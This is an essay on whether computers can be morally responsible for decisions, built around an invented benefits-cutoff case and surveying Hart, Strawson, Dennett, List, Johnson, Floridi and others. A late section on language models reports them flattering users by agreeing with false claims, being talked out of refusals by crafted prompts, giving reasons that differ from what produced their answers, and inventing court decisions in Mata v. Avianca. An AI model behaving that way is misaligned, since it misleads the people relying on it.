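# Whether computers can bear responsibility for the decisions they make, and what that would mean for the people affected

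## What does it mean to be responsible for a decision?

Moral philosophers and lawyers study who, or what, has to answer when a computer program determines what is decided about a person. Philosophers have written about this since at least the 1980s. An early entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, sorts their work into three questions: which people are responsible when the use of a computer does harm, whether a computer could itself be morally responsible, and when people may responsibly hand decisions over to one. Some philosophers and lawyers have proposed that the computer should carry at least part of the responsibility. What they are proposing depends on which of several meanings of "responsible" they intend.

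In an invented case, a public agency pays a woman a disability benefit of 900 a month. The agency uses a vendor's program to check the people it pays against earnings records. The program matches the woman to another person's earnings and marks her payment to be stopped. A caseworker sees the result on a screen and clicks "approve". After three months the agency owes her 2,700. She is the affected person, the one the decision benefits or harms, as distinct from the people who build, buy or run the system.

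### Hart's four senses

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four senses of "responsible": role, causal, capacity and liability. The philosopher Deborah Johnson reprints the story in *Responsibility*. In it, the captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He held the winter storms responsible, but the courts found him responsible for criminal negligence and for the loss of life and property.

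Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. It means only that something brought the outcome about, which is why the captain could say the storms were responsible. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, notes that objects, animals, events and conditions can all be causally responsible. The program was certainly responsible for the stopped payments in this sense, but very little follows from that.

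Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. Hart's best guess was that the term applies to fairly complex duties that require care over a long period, and not to a brief task such as a soldier picking up one piece of litter on orders. The agency has a role of this kind towards the people it pays, and the vendor has one towards the agency. The caseworker's position is less clear. He is responsible for the accuracy of each match if the agency employs him to check it against the file, but his job is closer to the soldier's task if he is employed only to click through a queue of matches.

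Liability-responsibility determines who must pay or be punished. It usually requires fault. According to the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Joel Feinberg divided this requirement into three parts: the act caused the harm, the agent was at fault for making harm likely, whether deliberately or through negligence, and the harm was of the kind the act made likely. Strict liability does not require fault. Johnson gives the example of a company that pays for a defect in its product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Under such a rule, the agency would owe the woman compensation even if nobody there had been careless.

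The doctors found that the captain had capacity-responsibility. A person has it if they can understand what the relevant norms require, reason about what to do in light of them, and control their conduct accordingly. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, describes the core of Hart's view as two capacities, to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour, and traces the idea back to Aristotle. The caseworker has both capacities. People who disagree about whether a computer could be morally responsible disagree mainly about whether a program could have either.

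Blame combines several of these senses. On Johnson's account, a person is typically blameworthy if he was able to understand and control what he did, did something he was not supposed to do (such as failing in a duty of his role), and thereby caused the harm. Her example is a bank's night guard who forgets to check a door and so lets a burglar in. The caseworker meets the first condition, which the storms do not, so the case against him depends on whether checking the match was his job.

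### Answering for a decision

When the money fails to arrive, the woman will probably ask why before she asks who is to blame, if she asks that at all. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) criticised both men for giving too little weight to this demand for an explanation. He held that responsibility at its most basic is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being. A person can do this by justifying the act, which means claiming that the reasons, taken together, supported it. A person can also offer an excuse, conceding that the reasons did not support the act but claiming to have had good reason for being frightened, confused or upset enough to do it.

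The explanation does not have to be a good one, but for Gardner it must include the agent's reasons. A caseworker who says he trusted the match because earlier matches had been right has answered for his decision, even if he has justified it badly. If someone shoves a man into a bystander, the man can describe the shove and the fall, but his account gives no reasons of his own because he was moved like an object. The program's log might record that two names and two dates of birth matched, and that would explain why the payment stopped. It is much less clear that the match was the program's reason for stopping the payment, in the way that the caseworker had reasons for clicking.

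A person is answerable for a decision when someone can justifiably demand their reasons for it. Duff's *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* treats responsibility as a relation in which a person is responsible for something, to some person or body, within a social practice. The caseworker might therefore have to explain himself to a manager but never to the woman. Accountability means having to answer to someone who can also judge the answer and impose consequences. If a clerk reads the woman the ground for the decision over the phone, she has an answer of a kind, but she can do nothing with it unless somebody has the authority to find it inadequate and restore her payment.

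Some philosophers divide these terms differently. David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued that a complete theory of responsibility needs all three. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability the agent's judgment, and accountability the agent's regard for others. On this view, an agent can be responsible in one way but not another, so a single yes or no about computers may be too coarse.

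Accountability also differs from liability. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote on computing and accountability in the 1990s, urged people to keep the two distinct, according to the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Liability concerns punishment and compensation for the victim, while accountability requires examining what everyone involved did. The agency could pay the woman the 2,700 from a fund for errors without ever learning why the match went wrong, and the next person with a common surname could lose money in the same way.

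### Three conditions for moral responsibility

An agent is morally responsible if it is fitting to praise or blame that agent for what it did. Most accounts share at least three conditions, according to a later entry under the same title, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012):

1. The agent has a causal connection to the outcome, and some control over it.
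2. The agent knows of the possible consequences and is able to consider them.
3. The agent can freely choose how to act.

Computers complicate all three. The vendor's engineers set the matching rule long before the woman's record came up, and the designers of such systems rarely see how the decisions affect individuals. The caseworker was present at the decision but may not have known how the program reached it. Judges in several American states were in a similar position when they used risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and found that they were inaccurate and seemed racially biased. That finding was controversial, but the investigation also showed that the judges did not fully understand how the algorithm calculated the scores, partly because it was proprietary. If everyone involved has an excuse of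 this sort, the result may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

Philosophers disagree most about the third condition. Many have taken it to mean that the agent could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts. In it, Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it by interfering with his deliberation. Black never interferes, because Jones does it on his own. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Black needs some way of knowing in advance what Jones will do. If a prior sign causally guarantees it, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, perhaps Jones could have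 done otherwise.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from such cases that responsibility depends instead on the process that actually produced the action. That process must be the agent's own and must be responsive to reasons, so that it could have led to a different action given a good enough reason. Others keep the older wording, "could have acted otherwise", and read it modestly. In *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, De Mesel (2022) quotes a 1995 reply in which P. F. Strawson explained the phrase as meaning that nothing overwhelming compelled the agent, who had the means and the opportunity to do something else and, ideally, knew what he was doing and was aware of other possibilities. For the caseworker, the questions are fairly practical ones, such as whether he could open the file, whether he had time to, and whether the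 system would have let him refuse.

### Resentment

Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) is about what people are doing when they hold one another responsible. Some philosophers had defended blame and punishment by arguing that they regulate behaviour in desirable ways. Strawson thought this left out something vital, and he looked for it in what are now called the reactive attitudes, the feelings of people who deal with each other directly, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt. If someone treads on another person's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt will arouse strong resentment. People resent the ill will or indifference that an injury expresses because they demand some degree of regard from one another.

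Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. The first, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", concerns the injury. It shows that the agent did not lack regard for the victim, and it leaves him a fully responsible agent. The second, such as "He's only a child", concerns the agent himself. Someone who makes this plea is inviting the victim to stop demanding regard from the agent and to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson wrote that one can fight or even negotiate with such a being, but cannot quarrel or reason with it.

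The caseworker who says he didn't know the earnings were another person's is making the first sort of plea. "It's only a program" is the second sort, and it seems a good one, because the natural response to a faulty matching program is to repair it or switch it off. Anyone who wants to hold the computer responsible must therefore show either that it could be a proper target of resentment or that some worthwhile kind of responsibility doesn't depend on the reactive attitudes.

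Some readers take Strawson to hold that being responsible is to be understood through a community's practice of holding people responsible, which might suggest that computers become responsible once enough people treat them as if they were. Critics object that this would put any such practice beyond criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility, R. Jay Wallace answers that the facts about responsibility do depend on the practice, but that the practice includes a commitment to fairness, which limits whom people may hold responsible. De Mesel argues that for Strawson the attitudes explain why people have the concept of responsibility, while conditions such as knowledge and the ability to do otherwise determine when it applies. On both views, the woman could be furious with the program even if it were only causally responsible.

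### When is a decision machine-made?

The caseworker's responsibility depends on how much he decided. In 1992, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn used a distinction between open-loop systems, which recommend an action the user is free to reject, and closed-loop systems, which make decisions and act on them without human oversight. They favoured open-loop systems because these keep the user actively involved in making decisions.

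If the benefits program served as an adviser, it would flag a possible match, and the caseworker would compare identity numbers, perhaps telephone the woman, and decide for himself. Under full automation, the payment would stop overnight and no employee would look at the case. The arrangement in the example falls between the two. The caseworker signs, but his signature doesn't affect the outcome, because his screen shows a result and a button and he has neither the information nor the time to disagree. A decision is machine-made if a program determines its content, whether or not a person formally signs it, so the term covers both this arrangement and full automation.

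Fischer and Ravizza's condition suggests a way to tell whether a caseworker made the decision he signed. Suppose the file had contained plain evidence that the earnings belonged to someone else. The caseworker made the decision if he would have found that evidence and refused to approve the match, but the program made it if he would have clicked "approve" regardless. This test is hard to apply because the rate at which a caseworker overturns matches doesn't by itself show whether he reviews them. If he overturns one in a thousand, he may be working with an excellent program or he may never open the files.

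The formal design of a system does not settle the matter either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. Two warships nearby had correctly identified it as civilian. According to the 2012 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they did not dispute the cruiser's identification because their captains believed its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. A caseworker with a queue to clear is in a weaker position to object than these trained officers, who had the right answer. Automation bias is the usual name for the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

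### The IBM line

The best-known statement against letting computers make decisions is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". It comes from a page of training material that people attribute to IBM and date to 1979.

The origin of the line "a computer can never be held accountable" is obscure. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced an image of it to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author said it came from an internal training in 1979. The page had turned up among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM has since used the line on its own website, in Bonderud's article *AI decision-making* (January 2025).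 The article opens with the line, credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", and ends by telling businesses that there is "no hard-and-fast line" for decisions driven by artificial intelligence. The evidence for the date and source is thin, since it consists of a photograph and one person's account, but this does not affect the strength of the argument.

The argument needs a further premise, that whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it. One could reject that premise and say it is enough for somebody to be accountable, such as the agency that chose to run the program. Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, shows why this may not be enough in practice. Someone refused a loan by a human adviser can ask for the reasons, call them biased, and go to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. Someone refused by a program may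 get no reasons, may be unable to enter a fact the program has no field for, and may not know whom to petition. Goetze adds that greater accuracy does not remove the problem, since even the most accurate system can make errors and someone has to be accountable for them. The point about missing fields applies to programs with fixed inputs, like the one that matched the woman to the wrong earnings. It would apply less to a system that could take an objection in ordinary language and revise its decision.

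People who propose making the computer itself responsible reject the first premise of the IBM argument, that a computer can never be held accountable. They have to explain what it would mean for the matching program to answer to someone, and what consequence anyone could impose on it that would matter to the program or to the woman.

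## Can a computer be morally responsible in the ordinary sense?

The program that stopped the woman's benefit can neither understand the reasons for or against stopping a payment nor guide its behaviour by them. Philosophers disagree about whether some other machine could. In 1989 John Ladd called it "a bit of an anthropomorphic nonsense" to ascribe moral responsibility to systems. According to the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, many writers on computing simply assumed the same. But a few argued that a computer could have beliefs and aims, and that it would be fitting to praise or blame a computer whose beliefs and aims were of the right kind.

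### From beliefs to blame

Philosophers call a mental state intentional if it is about something, whether or not it involves doing something on purpose. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of spiders is about spiders. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the draft of a chapter he published in 1997, Dennett (1996) relied on a practical test for such states that he first proposed in 1971. A thing is an intentional system if people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. A chess program passes this test because its opponent will do better by working out what it is trying to do to her king than by studying its circuits.

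William Bechtel used a modified version of this test in 1985. He held that a system that adapts to its environment can have states that really are about that environment, rather than just being conveniently described that way. If such a system makes decisions based on those states, the decisions are its own, and it could be responsible for them. According to the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bechtel held that the people who built it would still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility". The matching program does not qualify, because nothing in it changes when it stops the wrong person's payment. A program that tracked its mistakes and adjusted to them would come closer to qualifying.

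The last step in Bechtel's argument is the doubtful one. A dog has beliefs and aims and adapts to its surroundings, but few people think a dog is morally responsible for what it does. Dennett required more than ordinary beliefs for responsibility. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match. Dennett thought Deep Blue deserved the credit for the win because its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, did not find the winning moves, just as Kasparov's teachers did not win his games for him.

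Moral responsibility requires much more than earning credit for a chess game. Deep Blue had no information about the world beyond the board, so it could not have deliberately lost a game to save someone's life, and nobody could have blamed it for failing to. It also lacked what Dennett called higher-order intentionality, the ability to have beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. Dennett considered this ability necessary for moral responsibility, and an agent without it cannot consider its own aims and reject them. Deep Blue did avoid searching the same branch of moves twice, but its designers had built in that policy, and it could not examine the settings that governed its search and decide that they were bad.

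Dennett's example of a machine with this ability was HAL 9000, the fictional computer that kills members of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL remarks on its own suspicions and on how hard it finds them to put out of mind. Dennett considered the excuses a defence lawyer might offer for HAL, such as insanity, brainwashing and duress. These excuses would make no sense for the storm that sank the captain's ship, and the fact that they make sense for HAL is some evidence that HAL is the right sort of thing to blame.

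List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion by way of companies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Social scientists cannot explain how some firms and states behave without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. This is a provisional reason to think that these organisations really are agents.
2. Being an agent is not enough for responsibility. An agent must also be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs to make them, and control its choice.
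3. A well-organised company can meet these conditions. It has procedures, such as an ethics committee, for judging what it may do, and outsiders can challenge it with reasons.
4. Nothing about electronic hardware prevents a computer from meeting them too.

List pointed out that if a hurricane does enormous damage and no person is much to blame, it does not follow that the hurricane is to blame. Likewise, he did not argue that computers must be responsible because somebody has to be. He also thought the systems of 2021 still fell well short of moral agency.

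The comparison with companies is weakest at the third step. A company can weigh reasons because the people in it can. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. That may be right, but then the example shows only that a responsible agent need not be a human being, not that there could be one with no human beings in it. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, reject even the corporate case. They argue that the members of a group create it for their own purposes and remain in control of what it does, so it is unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right.

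James Moor's 2006 classification of ethical agents, described in the later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, helps show how much these arguments require. An implicit ethical agent has its developers' values built into its design, like a cash machine that protects people's accounts. An explicit one uses an ethical model to work out what would be right. A full one makes ethical judgments and can justify them, as people do. The matching program is an implicit ethical agent at best, while Dennett and List are discussing full ones. Moor thought that only experience would show whether anyone could build a full ethical agent, and in 2023 the entry reported that few philosophers, if any, believed anyone had built one.

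### Does a computer understand what it decides?

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that computers cannot be moral agents because they have no real intentional states. They relied on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a huge set of instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the instructions to pass out sensible answers. The man does everything that a computer running the program would do, yet he understands none of the Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. If Searle was right, this is true of every program, however advanced.

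Searle's case depends on a contrast between people, whose thoughts have meaning in themselves, and computers, whose symbols have only the meaning that people give them. Bechtel (1996), in *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, argued that this contrast is an illusion created by language. People can use words to describe what their other mental states are about, which makes it seem as though they know the meaning of their thoughts directly. He suggested that they are actually using one system of representation to describe another. This weakens the evidence for Searle's contrast but doesn't establish that any machine understands anything.

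Powers (2013) replies differently in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*. He thinks it is a mistake to conclude that a computer has no reasons because none can be found in its hardware, since nobody could find a person's reasons by inspecting neurons either. For Powers, a computer acts on its own reasons if it has intentional states that cause its behaviour, even if it is not conscious. This is more demanding than Dennett's test, because the states must cause the behaviour and not just be useful for predicting it. On this account, the match was the benefits program's reason for stopping the payment only if some state in the program represented the woman as having earnings and, together with some aim, caused the stop. A line of code that compares two dates of birth probably doesn't involve such a state.

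Deborah Johnson accepted much of the case for machine agency before rejecting its conclusion. In 2006 Johnson, in *Computer systems*, set out five conditions for an action:

1. The agent has mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause what it does.
4. What it does has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help.

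She thought that a computer's behaviour plausibly meets all of these except the first. In her example, John and Jack have exactly the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John picks up a gun and shoots her. The difference is that John formed an intention to act, which Johnson attributed to his freedom. Some computers are not deterministic either, but she replied that we cannot know whether they are undetermined in the way that matters morally. She admitted that this kind of indeterminacy is mysterious even in people.

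Johnson's conclusion that computers can never be moral agents on their own doesn't follow from her argument. If nobody can tell whether a machine's freedom is like a person's, we should be unsure whether machines have that freedom, rather than certain that they lack it. Her view of freedom is also contested. If John and Jack are alike in every belief and desire, it is hard to see what makes John's choice more than luck. Fischer and Ravizza would instead ask whether each man's decision came from a process of his own that responds to reasons, and a machine might have such a process even if it were deterministic.

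Johnson's second argument does not depend on freedom. A landmine kills a child years after a war. It exploded without anyone operating it, but treating it like a falling rock would be a mistake, because its designers made it to explode and soldiers put it there. Johnson then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer may no longer know how it works. Johnson argues that this changes nothing, because the program learns as someone programmed it to learn, and releasing something unpredictable is simply risky.

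I find no fault with her account of the designers, but it does not rule out the machine being responsible too. More than one agent can be responsible for the same harm, as Ladd himself observed about people. Bechtel wanted to hold the system responsible for some things and its makers for others.

### Regret, feeling and punishment

John Snapper took a middle position in 1985. He thought that computers can choose deliberately, even though a programmer controls the program, but that they lack the right attitude to their choices, such as regret. On the Aristotelian analysis he used, choices made without any such attitude are not voluntary, so the computer is not morally responsible for them. He still wanted the law to treat computers as liable for damages, which something like malpractice insurance would cover, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral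 Responsibility*. In a later chapter on medical decisions, he described the computer as an agent that people can deem responsible for certain kinds of error.

Criminal law does not require regret. Dennett points out that *mens rea*, the guilty mind that Anglo-American courts look for, consists of a purpose, a belief or negligence. A murderer who feels nothing is no less guilty, and Dennett thinks the unemotional Spock of *Star Trek* could be guilty too. Snapper could answer that most cold-blooded murderers are able to feel regret but don't. Dennett's real cases show that an agent can be responsible without regretting a particular act, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that could never regret anything, and his example of such an agent, Spock, is fictional.

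Whether Snapper's objection applies to later machines depends on what regret is. If regret consists in recognising a choice as wrong, giving that fact weight and choosing differently afterwards, engineers could perhaps build it. If regret also has to be felt, this engineering would be enough only if it also produced feeling. Dennett considered a similar question about HAL, whose "I'm afraid" might be a stock phrase inserted at suitable moments, or might express internal states that redirect its attention and change its priorities, much as fear does in people. He did not claim to know whether such states would be real emotions.

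Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that computers may act like moral agents but are "moral zombies" because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno has offered a reason why feeling might matter. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, he holds that understanding that something is wrong consists partly in having justified feelings about it. A program could classify the loss of 900 a month as severe hardship without knowing what hardship is like.

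Neither List nor Powers makes feeling a condition of agency, and the companies List discusses have no feelings. But people with feelings make a company's decisions, so companies are poor evidence that feeling is unnecessary. Dennett requires only a little empathy, because people who are very bad at imagining how others feel are still responsible for what they do. Those people can at least feel pain themselves, so their case doesn't settle whether responsibility requires feeling. Véliz's objection applies to any machine that isn't sentient, however capable, but not to a sentient one. List regarded conscious machines as very hypothetical.

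Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro also argued that a computer cannot be punished because it cannot suffer, and that it makes no sense to hold something responsible if nobody could punish it. Sparrow can still accept that a fraudster who dies before anyone discovers the fraud is to blame. As Hakli and Mäkelä explain his view, reward and punishment need only be conceivable, and it is easy to conceive of punishing the fraudster.

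A better reply is that punishment may not require suffering. A fine sets back a company's interests even though the company feels nothing, although critics will say that fines work only because managers and shareholders mind losing money. Bechtel suggested that whether switching a system off would punish it depends partly on whether the system has interests. He noted that researchers were trying to build systems with something recognisable as interests, but he did not settle the question. Deleting the matching program would not punish it, because it doesn't want anything. The agency might still find it useful to treat deletion as a sanction, which is the idea behind what Bernd Carsten Stahl calls quasi-responsibility.

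### Values that someone else installed

Many of these objections name a capacity that computers lack. Hakli and Mäkelä observe that engineers can always promise to add the missing capacity to the next model, and have claimed they can add virtually all such capacities. For the sake of argument, Hakli and Mäkelä imagine robots that are conscious, have emotions, reflect critically on their values and know what their actions will lead to. They argue that even these robots may not be responsible, because responsibility depends on how an agent acquired its capacities and values.

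They take this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one of his examples, Ann is a philosopher who autonomously works twelve hours a day. Mele compares her with a psychological twin who has the same relevant values and capacities because other people manipulated her. The twin is not autonomous, although nothing in her present mind distinguishes her from Ann. A robot whose engineers gave it its values would be in the twin's position. In 2016 Hakli and Mäkelä concluded only that the right capacities might not be enough. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, their 2019 article, states that a robot's history would deprive it of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

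Dennett takes the opposite view. He imagines a machine whose makers have given it false memories of growing up. If it has exactly the same abilities and dispositions as a machine that really lived through that past, he says, it has the same moral standing. He would also distinguish training from brainwashing by whether the agent can still think for itself afterwards, meaning that new evidence and arguments can still change its mind.

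List and Bechtel both compare designers to parents, who also shape their children. Parents who did their best are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. Larry May suggested to Bechtel that designers might instead resemble a person who gets drunk and then behaves unpredictably. That person is responsible for having got drunk, and perhaps designers are responsible in the same way for building unpredictable machines. Bechtel preferred the comparison with parents because designers, like parents, expect mostly good results. But designers choose their system's objectives, test it before release and can often correct it afterwards, and parents have much less of this control. The comparison with parents therefore suits a system that has learned a great deal from its own experience better than one that follows rules written by an engineer.

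Mele's twin also differs from a new robot, because manipulation overrides values that a person already has, and a new robot has none to override. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that this makes the robot worse off, since it never had values of its own. They tell a story about a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, comes to doubt what he is doing and ends up a peace activist. They wonder whether anyone could imagine a robot doing this. If a robot did change in this way, and for good reasons, the history of its new values would include more than engineering. On an account like Mele's, which makes history matter, that history should presumably count too.

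### Can an optimizing system respond to norms?

The machines that Bechtel, Dennett and Snapper knew could not discuss their decisions. Large language models can refuse some requests and write out reasons for their answers, although those reasons are not always the ones that produced the answers. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, February 2026) argues that this behavior is only mimicry, and that no system of this type can be governed by norms, however capable it becomes.

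Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. A rule forbids a particular output, while a norm, such as not asserting things without adequate evidence, also applies in situations nobody listed in advance. To be governed by norms, a system must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, no matter what it would gain elsewhere by crossing them, and to stop when it is about to cross one, even if carrying on would score higher.

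Sarma then describes how developers train these models. A model first learns to predict text. People rank samples of its output, and a second model learns from the rankings to score any output with a single number, the reward. Developers then adjust the first model to increase its expected reward. Sarma argues that using a single number allows any value to be traded for another. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will trade it for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma also argues that the system cannot truly stop, because it always moves on to the output with the highest score. Sarma concludes that the system bears no responsibility, and that the people who design, deploy and operate it bear all of it.

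The argument has a serious gap. Sarma's proof requires that maximizing the reward determine everything the running system does, and it does not. Developers use the reward to adjust the model during training. When the finished model answers a question, it ordinarily calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is and selects one. It does not calculate a reward, and the most probable text is not by definition the most rewarding.

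Sarma comes close to conceding this when discussing people. Evolution is also an optimizing process, so the argument might seem to show that humans cannot respond to norms. Sarma replies that evolution produced mechanisms that follow their own logic and do not track reproductive fitness as they operate. Likewise, a trained network follows the logic that training left in it and does not track reward as it operates. Sarma adds that the human brain has mechanisms for overriding its reward signals. That may be an important difference, but one would have to establish it by examining brains and networks, because it does not follow from the fact that training optimizes something.

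The claim that a maximizing system will always give up accuracy for enough user satisfaction is also too strong. Suppose that a system's score is *wa* + *s*, where *a* is 1 if an answer is accurate and 0 if it is not, *w* is the weight on accuracy, and *s* is user satisfaction, from 0 to a maximum of *S*. An inaccurate answer can score at most *S*, and an accurate one scores at least *w*. If *w* is greater than *S*, the system will never choose an inaccurate answer when an accurate one is available. With a weight of 100 and a maximum satisfaction of 10, satisfaction cannot reach the 101 points in Sarma's example. Sarma objects that a system with large penalties is still maximizing. But this objection concerns why the system stays within a boundary, and the proof was supposed to show that it could not stay within one.

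Sarma allows that a system combining an optimizer with other components might be different, and leaves this as an open question for engineers. Elsewhere, Sarma dismisses safety filters as external management of an instrument. But it isn't obvious which components belong to such a system. List counts a company's ethics committee as part of what makes the company a moral agent, even though the committee is separate from the sales department.

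Sarma's evidence about behaviour is more persuasive than the proof. Models agree with users' false statements, and cleverly worded prompts can get them to do what they would otherwise refuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, after it told them the decisions were real. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2022 and 2023, and people also flatter and make things up. The evidence indicates that these models responded to norms unreliably, which is a good reason not to leave a benefits decision to one, but it doesn't show that no trained system could do better.

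### Declining to build one

According to the later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that people may well be able to build artefacts with all the capacities of a moral agent, but do not have to. She sees no coherent reason to create artificial agents that people would then have to compete with.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility, or if legal representatives take on all of it for them. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replied that requiring moral machines is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. The option of using representatives also weakens List's case against Bryson, because society doesn't need machines to be responsible if their representatives are.

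Bryson defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible for its actions. This definition has the same problem as reading Strawson to mean that communities cannot be wrong about whom they blame. Small children or storms would be moral agents if a society deemed them responsible. But Bryson's advice doesn't depend on her definition. Even if capacities alone make something a moral agent, the benefits agency can still choose a program with none of those capacities.

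### What each verdict depends on

Some of these objections, such as Dennett's complaint that Deep Blue could not examine its own thinking, would not apply to better machines. Most of the others rest on premises about minds or responsibility that better performance would not settle.

| Verdict | Machines it covers | Disputed premise |
|---|---|---|
| Bechtel: could be responsible | Systems that adapt to their environment | States that guide adaptation have real meaning, and deciding on the basis of them is enough for responsibility |
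| Dennett: could be responsible | Systems with higher-order intentionality and knowledge of the world | Having beliefs is a matter of behaving in ways that beliefs explain, and the origin of a capacity is irrelevant |
| List: could be responsible | Systems that make and follow moral judgments, with knowledge and control | Responding to reasons is enough, with or without feeling |
| Friedman and Kahn: not responsible | Any computer | Running a program never amounts to understanding |
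| Johnson: not responsible alone | Any computer | Responsibility requires a kind of freedom that only humans have |
| Snapper (1985): not morally responsible | Any computer that cannot feel regret | A choice is voluntary only if the agent can have attitudes such as regret towards it |
| Hakli and Mäkelä: probably not responsible | Any engineered agent | Responsibility depends on how an agent acquired its values |
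| Véliz: not responsible | Any machine without sentience | Moral agency requires feeling |
| Sparrow and Asaro: not responsible | Any machine that cannot suffer | Responsibility requires that punishment be conceivable, and punishment requires suffering |
| Sarma: not responsible | Any system that works wholly by optimizing | Optimizing a single score in training fixes how the trained system decides |
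| Bryson: responsible only if society says so | Any machine | A society's decision, and not the machine's capacities, makes it a moral agent |

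## Can a computer carry a weaker responsibility, or a share of it?

Some philosophers set aside the question of whether a computer has understanding, freedom or feeling. They either describe a weaker kind of responsibility that it could bear without these capacities or give it a share of the responsibility that people already bear. The benefits agency could try either approach with its matching program without changing the code.

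### Accountable but not responsible

To ask whether a computer is to blame for a harm is to ask both whether it was the source of the harm and whether it deserves blame. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separated these questions in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They call an agent accountable if it is the source of something morally good or bad, and responsible only if it also has the mental states that make praise or blame fitting. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is the source of a good outcome, although it is only playing a game. Oedipus killed his father despite trying not to, so he was accountable but not responsible.

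This is an unusually thin sense of "accountable", since the dog does not have to answer to anybody.

For Floridi and Sanders, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

1. It is interactive, which means that it and its environment can act on each other.
2. It is autonomous, which means that it can change its internal state without an immediate prompt from outside.
3. It is adaptive, which means that its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

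An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. None of this requires free will or a mind.

Whether a system meets the conditions for being an agent depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. One of their examples is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After each game, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace made if it lost, doubles them if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. Eventually Menace stops losing. Someone who only watches a long series of games will see its play change and can call it an adaptive agent. Floridi and Sanders say it is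 not adaptive, and so not an agent, to an observer who also looks inside the boxes and sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads.

The matching program is not adaptive at any level. If the vendor replaced it with one that learned from caseworkers' corrections, the new program would be an agent to the caseworker, who cannot see the code, but not to the engineers, who can. Floridi and Sanders accept this kind of result, and they think the caseworker's level is the appropriate one for software whose code is hidden from its users. Oddly, this means the vendor could make its product a moral agent by keeping the code secret.

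They hold that some levels suit the purpose of an inquiry better than others. But if the purpose is to find out why the woman lost her money, the best level is surely the one that includes the code, and at that level the program is not an agent.

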